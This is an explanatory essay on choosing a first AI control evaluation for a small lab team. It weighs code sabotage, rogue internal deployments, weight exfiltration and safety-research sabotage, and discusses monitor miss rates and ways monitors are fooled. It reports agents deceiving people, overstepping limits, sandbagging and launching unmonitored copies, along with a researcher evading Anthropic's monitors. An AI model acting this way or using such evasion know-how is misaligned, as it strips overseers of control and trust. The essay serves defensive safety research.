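# Choosing the first threat for a small AI lab team's control evaluation

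## What a control evaluation measures, and what a small team must choose

AI control is a branch of AI safety research that studies safeguards meant to work even if an AI system is working against the people who run it. The problem has become practical because AI companies use their own models, including unreleased ones, to write code and do research. These models work as agents, which means they run commands, edit files and use other software over many steps with little human help. The safeguards include limits on what each agent can access, and monitors, which are people or programs that review an agent's actions and flag suspicious ones. A control evaluation tests whether such safeguards prevent or catch serious harm, assuming the AI is trying to cause it.

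A team of a few people inside a leading AI company, with little money and little backing from management, can run only one such evaluation at first, so it has to choose which harm to test for. The candidates here are code sabotage, unauthorized internal deployments, weight exfiltration (a model copying itself out of the company) and sabotage of safety research.

### Intent and safeguards

The chance that a model deliberately causes a given harm is the product of two other chances:

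$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{model tries}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{model tries})$$

The vertical bar means "given that". Tests of whether a model is well-meaning give evidence about the chance that it tries. In a "honeypot" test, for example, researchers give a model a seemingly unwatched opportunity to misbehave and record whether it does. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulated high-stakes scenarios in which AI agents covertly changed code and mislabelled transcripts. Such findings concern the model's inclinations, whereas a control evaluation tests whether a company's monitor would have caught the changed code. The testers make the chance of an attempt equal to one, usually by instructing a model to attempt the harm as skilfully as it can, and then count how often the safeguards fail.

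A model could pass every honeypot test at a company whose monitors would miss nine attacks in ten, or fail those tests at a company whose monitors would catch most attacks. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) therefore separate the two kinds of evidence. They sort arguments about risk into means, motive and opportunity, and place honeypot tests under motive and control evaluations under opportunity. They expect the argument that a model lacks the skill to do harm to weaken as models improve. They consider the argument that safeguards would stop the model strongest when the company keeps attacking its own safeguards to check them. In the long run they think motive will matter most, because controls alone would be a fragile defence against a powerful model with harmful motives. A good result in a control evaluation therefore supports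 a claim about particular safeguards and models of roughly the tested strength, and the evaluation needs to be repeated over time.

For example, *Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025) describes a very cautious developer as one that wants less than a 1% chance that its AIs escape in the first year of deployment, and less than a 5% chance if the model is trying hard to get round the safeguards. If escapes happen only when a model tries, the two limits are equivalent when the chance of trying is 20%. Below 20%, the 5% limit is stricter. A control evaluation can directly check only the 5% limit, but a team can do this without first settling how likely the model is to be malicious, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

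Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, breaks the calculation down more finely in its August 2026 risk report. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company multiplies the probability that a kind of misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards leave unmitigated. Mowshowitz accepts this as accounting but doubts that anyone can measure the terms. A control evaluation is an attempt to measure the last term for one threat. In the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had evaluated its automatic monitors in some respects but had not evaluated them end to end.

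### What the test needs

A team can't test safeguards against harm in general, so it needs a threat model, which is a description of who might cause harm, how, and with what result. It then needs an environment where an agent can attempt the harm, a harmless event that stands in for the bad outcome, and a measure of success.

To test for weight exfiltration, for example, a team might give an agent an ordinary engineering task in a closed copy of part of the company's systems. A file of random numbers could stand in for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and the file's arrival on a second machine that the team also owns could stand in for exfiltration. The team would measure the miss rate, which is the share of harmful attempts that the monitor fails to flag. It would also have to count false alarms on honest work, because a monitor that flags everything has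 a miss rate of zero but is useless.

Little of this carries over to a different threat. If the agent is supposed to be sabotaging safety research, it doesn't move any files, so the stand-in becomes something like a wrong conclusion in an experiment's write-up. The team then needs a way to tell planted errors from honest ones before it can score a monitor. The choice of threat therefore comes before the rest of the design, and a team that chooses badly cannot easily reuse its work for another threat.

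### Ten people on the inside

In his essay, Shlegeris, who works on AI control at the safety research organisation Redwood Research, discusses how little a team may have to work with. He sorts AI developers into regimes by their willingness to act on the risk. In the "safety case" regime, the developer holds itself to limits like the 1% and 5% above, though he thinks competition will probably prevent this. A "rushed reasonable" developer takes the risk seriously but is too hurried to implement safeguards carefully. A "rushed unreasonable" developer is bad at safeguards and unwilling to put much effort into them. In the last regime, "existential war", a developer fears defeat by an enemy as much as it fears an AI takeover and accepts far larger risks.

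Shlegeris's ten people work for a rushed, unreasonable developer. The company pays lip service to AI risk but does not take seriously the possibility that a model could scheme against it. Employees can mostly go ahead with work they want to do, so the ten have some freedom, as long as letting them work is easier for the company than firing them. Shlegeris concludes that their work must be cheap and must require almost nothing from colleagues, because the company will roll back a safeguard that makes someone else's work harder. The team can use complicated machinery as long as nobody outside the team has to deal with the complexity.

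Readers disputed both constraints in the replies. Shlegeris had imagined the team with 3% of the company's compute, the processing power available for training and running models. A commenter who had argued for that figure reasoned that ten people among a thousand researchers would get 1% by headcount, and that they could obtain more because some of what they want to do, such as monitoring internal use, is so obviously reasonable. Another, whom later replies call Rohin, also started from 1% but guessed 0.3%, because safety teams use less compute than the teams that build models and the company will see less value in their work. A third thought 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised its superalignment team (20% of its compute to date, over four years). This commenter said the company then withdrew that pledge.

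It is safer to plan with the lower guesses. A team of three in the same company would get 0.3% by headcount, or about 0.1% after Rohin's discount. But he did not think the disagreement mattered much, because he believed a team could do useful safety work with 0.3%.

Rohin gave more weight to the other constraint. He thought there were "approximately zero useful things" that leave everyone's workflow untouched, because production systems are complicated and anyone who changes them risks breaking them. Someone replied that this view came from his experience at Google, whose systems are more complicated than most. Rohin then made an exception for monitoring internal deployments asynchronously, which means reviewing records after the fact instead of holding up work. He said the team could also win goodwill by using the same records for analyses that the company wanted anyway.

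An evaluation fits that exception better than most safeguards do, because the team can run it on its own copy of a system, with its own agents, without stopping anyone else's work. The team still needs colleagues' help to learn how the real system works, and commenters warned that information flows badly by default in any fast-moving company of a thousand people. One of them added that secrecy between departments might make it worse. A threat therefore has an advantage, regardless of how dangerous it is, if the team can build its test environment from what it already knows.

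### Four candidates, eight pathways

In code sabotage, an agent asked to update the company's login software leaves in a security hole that an intruder could later use. In an unauthorized internal deployment, an agent starts more copies of itself on the company's computers, outside the monitoring system. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) uses the term "rogue deployment" for agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. In weight exfiltration, the agent copies its own weights to a server the company does not control. In sabotage of safety research, an agent running an experiment on whether a new model deceives its users alters the data so that the model looks honest.

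Anthropic's February 2026 report has a longer list of eight "pathways", which are intermediate outcomes that could lead to a catastrophe. For each pathway, Anthropic estimates how often a model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest actions would be, and rates how much monitoring and related safeguards reduce the risk. The August edition keeps the same eight, with minor wording changes. The last column of the table below matches them to the four candidates.

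| Pathway | Frequency of bad actions | Complexity | Protection from monitoring | Nearest candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) on safety research | High | Low | Weak | Sabotage of safety research |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Low | High | Moderate | Sabotage of safety research |
| Code backdoors to help future misaligned models | Low | High | Moderate | Code sabotage |
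| Poisoning the training data of future models | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | None |
| Self-exfiltration and autonomous operation | Low | High | Moderate | Weight exfiltration |
| Persistent rogue internal deployment | Moderate | High | Weak | Unauthorized internal deployment |
| Sabotage of research at other AI developers | Varied | Varied | Moderate | None |
| Sabotage of decisions in major governments | High | Moderate | Weak | None |

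Three pathways fall outside the four candidates. Two concern other organisations, whose systems a small team inside one company cannot copy or change. The third, data poisoning, is harder to exclude because it happens in-house and agents already help to generate data at Anthropic. But the damage is in what a later model learns, so a team would have to train a model to see it.

The match is also looser than it looks in a table. Code sabotage covers any fault that an agent plants in software, while Anthropic's backdoor pathway covers only vulnerabilities left for later models to find. Buggy code also falls under Anthropic's diffuse sandbagging pathway, and damaging targeted bugs fall under targeted sabotage. Anthropic also counts a rogue deployment that lasts less than a few days as targeted sabotage of research. Code sabotage is a method that an agent could use to undermine safety research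 or to gain access to the weights. A team that builds a coding environment may therefore be able to reuse parts of it for another threat, though it would have to change the stand-in and the scoring.

People disagree about how far to trust the list. Anthropic claims that the pathways are representative enough that a strong case against each gives fairly high assurance overall, though it concedes that nobody understands the space of such risks deeply. Mowshowitz rejects this, arguing that if a company prepares for eight dangers it has listed, its success against them is poor evidence about a ninth that it did not foresee. Outside scrutiny has been limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and they call their review relatively lightweight.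 Mowshowitz's objection is strong against using the list to show that a company is safe, but a team choosing one threat to test only needs the listed threats to be real possibilities.

### Concentrated and diffuse threats

The frequency column matters for the whole test because a concentrated threat can do grave harm in a few actions, while a diffuse threat needs many small bad actions over time. In Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control*, Ryan Greenblatt concludes that when a few actions are enough, the company must sometimes block a suspicious action until someone has reviewed it, and the review must be quick because work is waiting. When harm builds up slowly, the company can let the work proceed and review it later.

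Weight exfiltration is the clearest concentrated threat of the candidates. An unauthorized deployment can also begin with a few actions, but Anthropic rates its frequency as moderate because the agents would have to keep operating undetected. Code sabotage is concentrated if one backdoor is enough to cause the damage, and diffuse if the damage comes from many slightly faulty pieces of work. Anthropic's list includes one concentrated and one diffuse form of safety research sabotage.

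A monitor can protect poorly against a threat that needs only one bad action but fairly well against a threat that needs many. Suppose it misses 90% of bad actions, and so misses a one-action threat nine times in ten. If a threat needs twenty actions, the chance that the monitor misses all of them is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so it catches at least one 88% of the time. Anthropic uses similar reasoning when it argues that a few unambiguous detections could lead it to withdraw a model from important work or monitor it much more closely. In its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), the company had likewise found its evidence more reassuring about harms that need long, reliable evasion than about harms from one-off actions.

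But the calculation assumes that each action gives the monitor a fresh and independent chance, and that a flag is evidence of sabotage. Diffuse sabotage can break both assumptions. Anthropic expects a sandbagging model to reveal itself mostly in its written reasoning, but admits that the model may not reason about underperforming when the way to do it is obvious. The monitor would then have only a mediocre piece of work to judge, and honest models produce those too. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that the company acknowledged in an October 2026 filing with the US securities regulator that its monitoring may fail to detect subtle or diffuse misbehaviour. A miss rate per action is therefore the wrong thing to report for a diffuse threat. The team would have to measure, over a much longer run of work, whether anyone noticed the pattern.

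Concentrated threats are easier to score, but the obvious remedy is to block actions, which interrupts colleagues, and Shlegeris's ten people must avoid that. As a commenter on Greenblatt's essay points out, some concentrated threats leave time for slow review instead. One batch of poisoned training data could be catastrophic, but the company has until the next training run to catch it. Dangerously insecure code that seldom runs also leaves time for review. Copying out the weights does not, because the company cannot get them back afterward.

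### Three criteria

The first criterion is tractability on a small budget, meaning that a few people can build the environment, run enough trials and score them with little help from others. Relevance to real internal use is a separate criterion. Anthropic reported in February that it was deploying Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, across research, model training, security and safeguards, in some settings with no human operator. A threat is relevant if agents doing that kind of work would have the access and opportunity to carry it out. A test with a dummy weights file gives an unambiguous score, but the score matters little if the company's agents have no way to reach the real weights.

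The remaining criterion is leverage over lab policy, which is the chance that someone with authority would change a rule, a permission or a monitor because of the result. The ratings in the table suggest that a result on code backdoors would have more leverage than one on persistent rogue deployments. Anthropic already says publicly that monitoring gives weak protection against persistent rogue deployments, so a high miss rate there would confirm what it has said. A high miss rate on code backdoors would count against a protection that the company rates as moderate and relies on. Laws in several places now address the risks of internal use, so developers also have to account for such reliance more often.

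The criteria deliberately leave out severity. Greenblatt puts unauthorized internal deployments at the top of his list, but he is ranking threats to prevent, and an evaluation prevents nothing until somebody acts on it. Its value depends on both how severe the threat is and how likely the test is to lead to a fix. Suppose one threat is ten times as severe as another, but testing it has only a 2% chance of leading to a fix, against 40% for the lesser threat. If the fixes are equally good, testing the lesser threat first is worth twice as much.

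The figures are invented, and a large enough gap in severity would reverse the answer. An easy first test is also risky because managers may take a good score on a minor threat as reassurance about the major ones. But some of the work carries over to later tests. Greenblatt expects that developers can often adapt countermeasures built for concentrated failures to more diffuse ones. A team that has had one result accepted will also find it easier to ask for the compute and colleagues' time that a harder test needs.

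## The case for starting with code sabotage

Code sabotage probably takes the least work to test of the four threats. A company that writes software already has a record of every past change, automated tests that show whether its programs still work, and engineers who can explain what is wrong with a change. A small team can build most of an evaluation from these. The worry about starting here is that most software isn't important enough for a fault in it to contribute to a catastrophe.

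### Faults and security holes

An agent can sabotage software by making it crash, give wrong answers or run slowly enough to delay a project. Ordinary use of the software then causes the damage. An agent can instead leave a security hole. The software still works as users expect, and harm comes only if an attacker or a later model finds and exploits the hole.

These two forms of sabotage need different checks. An automated test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the right answers, so it catches many faults that make software fail. It usually misses security holes, because a program with one can still handle every ordinary input correctly. A team that tests for holes needs a further check, such as a script that tries to do something the software ought to forbid, run in a closed copy of the system. People tend to notice failing software eventually, but a security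 hole can stay in the code for months until a model able to exploit it comes along.

### Anthropic's assessment of code backdoors

Anthropic has listed "code backdoors to help future misaligned models" among its risk pathways since its 2025 pilot report. The pathway covers only security holes, and according to Anthropic's February report, it would lead to catastrophe only under demanding conditions. The planted hole must make the company's systems much easier to compromise than existing vulnerabilities already do. It must also be fairly easy for later models to find and hard for Anthropic's staff to notice.

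The last two conditions are hard to meet together. Later models could meet both by being far more capable than the people checking the code, but Anthropic argues that such models would gain little from a vulnerability they had planted, presumably because they could find others. Anthropic therefore expects a saboteur to need a lot of strategic thinking, many attempts, or both, as well as skill at not raising alarms. The model might also give engineers an innocent explanation for suspicious-looking code.

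Anthropic names three things that lower the risk and rates each of them a "moderate" mitigating factor:

- **The model's inclinations.** Anthropic thinks Claude Opus 4.6 very unlikely to have goals consistent enough to drive many attempts. Its honeypot tests on important internal code also turned up no competent, subtle sabotage.
- **Monitoring.** A backdoor would have to get past the engineers working with the model, an automatic monitor that reads records of its coding sessions afterwards, and checks on pull requests, which are proposed changes awaiting approval. Anthropic reviews security-relevant code much more consistently than early research code.
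- **Ordinary security tools.** The company limits and watches traffic to the internet and between its computing clusters, which makes a hole harder to exploit even if nobody has found it.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees that this pathway adds little risk and rates both the reasoning and the information behind that claim "sufficient". But METR has doubts about the evidence behind two of the factors. Anthropic's case for monitoring depends partly on Opus 4.6 being bad at subtlety, and METR considers the evidence on the model's ability to conceal things limited because Anthropic did not try to bring that ability out with strong methods such as extra training. METR also expects models can recognise honeypots as artificial, which weakens the evidence about the models' inclinations.

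In one of its own tests, Anthropic found Opus 4.6 significantly better than earlier models at slipping suspicious side tasks into normal work when told to do so. METR expects that further training could raise the score. But Anthropic told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performs worse than reported. METR therefore worried slightly less about this result and slightly more about undetected problems in the other experiments. A control evaluation on the company's own code would address part of this uncertainty, since it measures whether reviewers catch a model that is trying to be subtle.

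Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, again rates the three factors as moderate. The company now thinks a model would most likely create a vulnerability as a side effect of getting around an obstacle in some other task, and it has no evidence that the model would hide the vulnerability. Anthropic also lowered its rating of internal monitoring against weight exfiltration from moderate to weak. It left the rating for backdoors unchanged, so its case on backdoors still depends on monitoring.

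### How good the monitor has to be

Anthropic argues that catching a fairly low percentage of backdoor attempts would probably be enough. The LessWrong post *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic* (2026) describes the August version of this argument, which covers reversible harms in general. On this account, a model intent on causing harm would probably try several times, and many of those attempts would be monitored. The company would detect at least one and then deal with the problem.

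A team can turn "fairly low" into a number by reversing the earlier calculation for a threat that needs twenty actions. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of $n$ attempts, the monitor must catch each with a probability $p$ such that $1-(1-p)^n = 0.95$. It must therefore catch 14% of attempts if the model makes twenty, 45% if it makes five, and 95% if it makes only one. This assumes the attempts are independent. If the model repeats a trick the monitor can't detect, making more attempts doesn't raise the chance of catching it. An evaluation can check for this by planting several different kinds of fault and reporting the miss rate for each.

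The test does not cover the last step in the argument, in which the company deals with what it has found. The August report says that mitigating backdoors "should be possible" and that Anthropic would pay for it if required. Mowshowitz objects to this assurance and wants the company to say beforehand what would count as "required" and what it would then do. The team can at least ask its managers the same questions before it runs the test.

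### Why the setting suits a small team

Coding is one of the main things AI companies use agents for. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Claude now writes a large majority of the code that Anthropic merges into its production software. The team therefore doesn't need to argue that agents could be in a position to sabotage code.

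The team can also build tasks from past code changes instead of inventing them. For each task, it restores the code to its state just before a change and gives an agent the original request. The engineer's solution serves as an honest example for comparison, and the tests written at the time show whether the agent did its job. Those tests matter because a saboteur that failed the assigned task would attract attention anyway. Since these changes closely resemble what the monitor reads in daily use, they give the team a more believable count of false alarms than made-up exercises would.

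Engineers elsewhere in the company can judge the outcome too. If the team shows them a faulty change that the company's monitor approved, they can run the code and see the fault. A planted error in the interpretation of a safety experiment is much easier to dispute. Grading still takes some work, especially for security holes, but the team can do most of it with scripts.

### Most code is not critical

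Suppose the monitor misses half the faults that a model plants in an internal web page showing the canteen menu. A manager could reasonably dismiss the result because nobody checks that page carefully and nothing depends on it. The result wouldn't apply to the login system, where reviewers take more care. A good score on the menu page wouldn't apply there either, because a saboteur would put more effort into a fault that mattered.

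The remedy is to draw the tasks from code that matters. Greenblatt thinks that work where a few bad actions could do serious damage is rare, and that companies should find it pretty easy to identify such work and review it more closely. If he is right, a team can identify it too.

Many of these pieces of code matter because other safeguards depend on them. Greenblatt describes "internal security invariants", properties a company needs to keep true at all times, such as having a monitor watch every agent in internal use. Software maintains these properties, and agents increasingly write software. An agent that weakened the program for tracking agents would do no immediate harm, but it or a later model could then start an unauthorized internal deployment with less chance of discovery. More generally, Greenblatt says that sabotaged security work makes security failures more likely.

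Here is how a team might choose. It starts from an outcome that the company clearly wants to prevent, in this case agents at work with nobody watching them, and lists the software that stands in the way. Say there are three candidates:

| Software | Who would notice a fault? | Can the team copy and test it? | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard showing how busy the agents are | Its users, within a day | Easily | No: little harm |
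| Login service | Perhaps nobody for a long time | Only with much help from the security team | Later |
| Register that lists each agent as it starts and passes the list to the monitor | Perhaps nobody, because the monitor would seem to work normally | Yes: engineers and agents change it often, and it has tests | First |

The team copies the register into a closed environment and builds tasks from past changes to it. After an agent finishes a task, the team starts fifty harmless test agents and counts how many appear in the register. If the ordinary tests pass but the register lists fewer than fifty, the sabotage has worked. The team then checks whether the monitor flagged the change. No agent has to escape monitoring on the real system, and the team doesn't have to build the much larger environment in which an agent could exploit the gap in the register.

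This answers most of the objection, but two problems remain. The register may have only a few dozen suitable past changes. And if Anthropic is right that a hole would most likely arise while a model was working around an obstacle, it might appear in code that nobody had identified as critical. The team should therefore report its result as a finding about the register, not about the whole codebase.

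### Honest mistakes

Agents also write faulty code without meaning any harm. Anthropic has changed whether its definition of the threat covers such code. In February it included innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations. In April it excluded "honest mistakes", and Mowshowitz reports that the August edition also excludes sloppy code. But a reviewer who finds a faulty line cannot apply these exclusions, because the line may look the same whether or not the agent meant harm.

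How much this matters depends on the rate of accidental faults. Suppose 1,000 changes include one with a planted fault and fifty with serious accidental ones, and a reviewer finds 80% of each kind. The reviewer can expect to find forty accidental faults and 0.8 planted ones, so the chance that a fault the reviewer finds is sabotage is about 2%. With only five accidental faults, that chance would be about 17%.

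These figures are invented, and the team should replace them with its own. An industry average would be a poor substitute, because the rate depends on the model, the code and the reviewers. The obvious source is the company's record of reverts, which are merged changes that engineers later undid. The team can compare the revert rate for AI-written changes to the register with the rate for changes that people wrote. Reverts are an imperfect measure of defects, because engineers sometimes undo sound code when plans change and never undo a fault that nobody has noticed. Reading a random sample of the changes that were not reverted would give the team some idea of how many faults the revert rate misses.

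In the evaluation, the team knows which faults it had the model plant, so it can score the monitor without guessing at motives. The company also has to repair a dangerous fault whether or not anyone intended it. Intent matters only afterward, when the company decides whether to look for more sabotage. Anthropic expects that catching a few attempts at targeted sabotage of safety research would lead it to search for the others, and its argument about backdoors seems to need the same step. If an engineer fixes a planted security hole as if it were a routine bug, nobody starts that search.

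For this reason the team should count both the planted faults that reviewers stop and the ones that somebody reports as possible sabotage. If reviewers stop thirty faults out of forty but report only four as suspicious, the company keeps out 75% of the bad code but notices only 10% of the time that a model may be working against it. That 10% is below the 14% shown above to be necessary even for a model that makes twenty attempts.

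Anthropic's monitoring shows that searching for intent can lose true alarms. Mowshowitz describes a second stage that filters the first stage's alarms before people see them. It cuts false alarms by a factor of roughly 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true ones. A small team can plant faults in real code to find out whether its own company's filter has the same weakness.

### Familiar ground

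Early published control studies used coding tasks, so a team that starts with code sabotage may use its one evaluation to confirm what researchers already know. Mowshowitz provides some evidence for this worry, reporting that a METR staff member attacked Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses, but none as severe as those the company already knew about. Another test on code might well add little at a company that has studied its monitors this closely.

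A small team at a less careful company can save time by using published studies to design its test, but it can't learn from them how often its own company's reviewers miss a planted fault. That rate can also change as the reviewers change. In its April update, Anthropic still cited human review of Claude's work as a safeguard. Mowshowitz writes that by August its pull-request reviews ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and he infers that people no longer do most internal code review. When one model checks another's code, the miss rate can change with each new version of either, and a team that has kept its tasks and scripts can rerun the test with little extra work.

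Greenblatt's ranking, which puts unauthorized deployments first, also depends on the company, because it assumes a developer willing to pause for about six months to reduce the risk. For a less willing developer, he would give higher priority to getting useful, unsabotaged work out of its models, because preventing unauthorized deployments might not be feasible. Within that work, he ranks easily checked safety research first and puts security improvements and the code that implements safety methods in the group just below it.

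## The case for starting with unauthorized internal deployments

Greenblatt ranks unauthorized internal deployments first among the threats that AI control should prevent. At their worst, they would give agents power over everything else the company does with its computers, including its safety research. A full test needs a realistic copy of the company's infrastructure, which a small team can't build without help from other teams. But it can start by checking whether the company knows which agents it is running, which takes much less work.

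### What makes a deployment unauthorized

In Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, Shlegeris calls a deployment "rogue" if it lacks the safety measures that the developer applies to all other uses of its model. He separates AI catastrophes that happen while the safeguards are running from those that happen after the safeguards fail once and a model starts running without them.

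He worries about rogue deployments because starting one may take far less work than causing a catastrophe. A model of roughly human ability would need many actions to gain power on a global scale, and each action gives the safeguards another chance to catch it. But if the model already works on a machine that holds its weights, a short program might be enough to start an unmonitored copy, which can then take the remaining actions.

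A copy could also run outside the company if the model's weights were exfiltrated. Shlegeris thinks internal deployments may be much harder to prevent than exfiltration, which a company can guard against by limiting how much data leaves its datacenter. Internal deployments are easier to end, though, because the company knows where the machines are and can shut them all down if it has to.

Organisations define the threat differently, and the differences affect what a team would count:

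| Source | What counts |
|---|---|
| Shlegeris | Any deployment without the usual safety measures, whoever started it |
| Greenblatt | Copies in the company's datacenter that the developer neither monitors nor tracks |
| METR | Agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | A copy with reduced safeguards that runs unmonitored on company systems for a sustained period |

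If an engineer switches off an agent's monitoring because it slows the work down, Shlegeris would count this, since he includes employees who skip safety steps out of laziness. METR's definition doesn't seem to cover it, because a person started the agent and knows about it. If an agent starts a second agent without asking anyone, and the monitor reads the records of both, that fits METR's definition but not Shlegeris's. A team therefore needs to record whether a person authorized each agent it finds and whether the monitor covers it.

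### Small and severe versions

In the worst case Greenblatt describes, the agents have a large share of the company's computing power, such as 25%, and permission to tamper with any program in the datacenter. He thinks they would in effect control the company's core operations. They could research weapons or cyberattacks, sabotage the company's safety research, and alter the safety methods the company applies to its next models.

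At the other end of the range, a small deployment can be a step toward a severe one. Shlegeris imagines a model that has 100 GPU-hours for a training job (a GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour) and uses some of them to run itself. He thinks ten GPUs for one hour could be enough for thousands of unrestricted actions, which the model could use to look for a way to set up a longer-lasting deployment.

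Someone watching the company's total chip use would notice a severe unauthorized deployment much more easily than a small one. In a company with 100,000 GPUs, a severe deployment would take 25,000, leaving other projects short. A deployment on ten GPUs would take 0.01%, which nobody would notice in the overall figures.

This is one reason to doubt that the severe version could happen soon. Greenblatt thinks it becomes most plausible once AI systems do most AI research and development on their own, because people would then know much less about what their computers are doing. He still calls the viability of such deployments "quite unclear" and wants security experts to study it.

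Public evidence doesn't settle how close any company is to that point. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up research there, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations. A team inside a company may be able to judge better, but it would be safer to design a first test around small deployments because they don't depend on the answer.

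### Greenblatt's ranking

In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt orders the priorities for AI control roughly as follows:

1. Prevent or catch unauthorized internal deployments.
2. Get useful work from AI systems without sabotage, starting with safety research that is easy to check, then other software work that people can check fairly well, then partly checkable work such as biodefense.
3. Prevent or catch other security failures, including weight exfiltration.
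4. Prevent AI systems from manipulating or persuading people on a large scale.
5. Make it harder for AI systems to underperform deliberately on tests of their abilities, or to manipulate experiments on them.
6. Get useful, unsabotaged work on tasks that are much harder to check, such as conceptual research and strategic advice.
7. Prevent blatant large-scale harm to outsiders, such as terrorism or hacking, by agents that are still under the company's safeguards. He thinks this may be very easy.

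Unauthorized deployments come first largely because a severe one would make most of the other harms possible. Agents with that much access could change a program after its code review, so they wouldn't need to get a fault past the reviewer. They could also alter the results of safety experiments directly. Greenblatt considers weight exfiltration less threatening because a copy outside the company would probably have much less computing power and no inside access to the company's work.

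He ranks unsabotaged work second because he hopes that people can use AI systems to develop more capable, trustworthy successors and then hand over to them. Sabotage could make that plan fail even if every agent stayed on its assigned task. Code sabotage falls mostly under this priority. Sabotage of safety research falls under the second, fifth or sixth priority, depending on how easily people can check the work and whether the agent is running the experiment or is its subject.

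The case for ranking unauthorized internal deployments first depends on the severe version of the threat, which Greenblatt doubts is feasible. If agents can't yet take over a quarter of a datacenter, the argument for acting now must rely on small deployments growing into large ones. That is plausible, but it is a weaker argument than one would expect from the ranking alone.

### A developer with less will

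Greenblatt's order holds for a developer willing to pause for six months. For a developer less willing to pause, he would put useful, unsabotaged work first, since prevention might be infeasible. For one likely to pause for more than five years, he might rank weight exfiltration above useful work, because an escaped copy could make a long pause unworkable.

The ten people in Shlegeris's essay work for a company that would never consider a six-month pause, so they can't use Greenblatt's ranking to justify starting with unauthorized deployments. Greenblatt's qualification of that ranking is a reason for them to focus on useful work instead.

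But he is ranking harms to prevent, and an evaluation is of little use unless the company can realistically act on the result. Some remedies for this threat are much harder to adopt than others. Rebuilding the company's systems so that agents never work on machines that hold model weights could disrupt many projects. Keeping a complete list of running agents is much easier, and a company might do it for other reasons, such as controlling its spending.

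A team at a company unwilling to pause should test only the protections that take little effort. A developer that would pause for six months could reasonably support the full evaluation and have its security engineers help build it.

### METR's findings at four companies

The broadest public evidence on this threat comes from the *Frontier Risk Report* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The report covers 16 February to 16 March 2026 at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited written reasoning, along with non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and agreed with that company on which non-public facts METR could publish. It then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve.

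METR organised its evidence by means, motive and opportunity, the same division that Delaney and colleagues use for risk reports. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises what it found:

- **Means.** Agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was cheap to check. They were much weaker at stealth, strategic judgment and anticipating an opponent.
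- **Motive.** When tasks were hard, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.
- **Opportunity.** The companies' monitors caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied and an attacker could disable or fool them.

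METR also drew on a separate exercise in which one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile model. The researcher got past Anthropic's monitors with modest effort, but METR thinks current models would find that very hard.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small unauthorized deployments. The agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant size from an active investigation, or kept one running despite a high-priority effort to shut it down.

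An agent can start an unauthorized deployment without planning to take power. Anthropic wrote in April that Claude Mythos Preview might conceivably launch one to finish a task, for example to get around limits on its permissions or on how many requests it could make. The company rated its evidence that the model wouldn't start such a deployment as a weak mitigating factor. It was more confident that the model wouldn't use one to cause harm, and rated that factor moderate.

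METR's reassuring conclusion also depends on the company reacting. People investigate when they have reason to suspect a problem, and a deployment on ten GPUs may not give them one. The finding that agents couldn't survive a determined search therefore offers little reassurance if a company has no routine way of noticing them.

### The limits of the METR report

METR admits that its process was not designed to hold companies firmly to account. Any participant could have left without public notice before approving the release of its non-public information. The four named companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether a fifth joined and then withdrew.

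Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it says that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

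METR stands by its conclusions, and these limits give little reason to reject its broad finding. But they make the report less useful to a team inside one of the four companies, because the team can't tell from it whether its employer's safeguards are better or worse than the others'. A commenter on METR's summary argued that evaluators need their relationship with companies more than companies need the evaluation. A small internal team has the same problem, since it needs colleagues' goodwill to get information about their systems.

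### No repeat so far

The findings are also getting old. METR expected agents to become substantially better at sustaining unauthorized deployments within months. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026 but appears not to have published one by early December.

Its autumn publications were narrower. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report under terms that let Anthropic veto publication, although the company made no redactions. METR's November assessment covered research speed at one company. Later that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented evidence about public models, so it can't replace an assessment of internal ones.

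The risk may have grown since March. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. That estimate covers much more than unauthorized deployments. METR concluded that small deployments were plausible. Still, a team should treat that conclusion as a minimum and not assume that agents still can't keep a deployment going.

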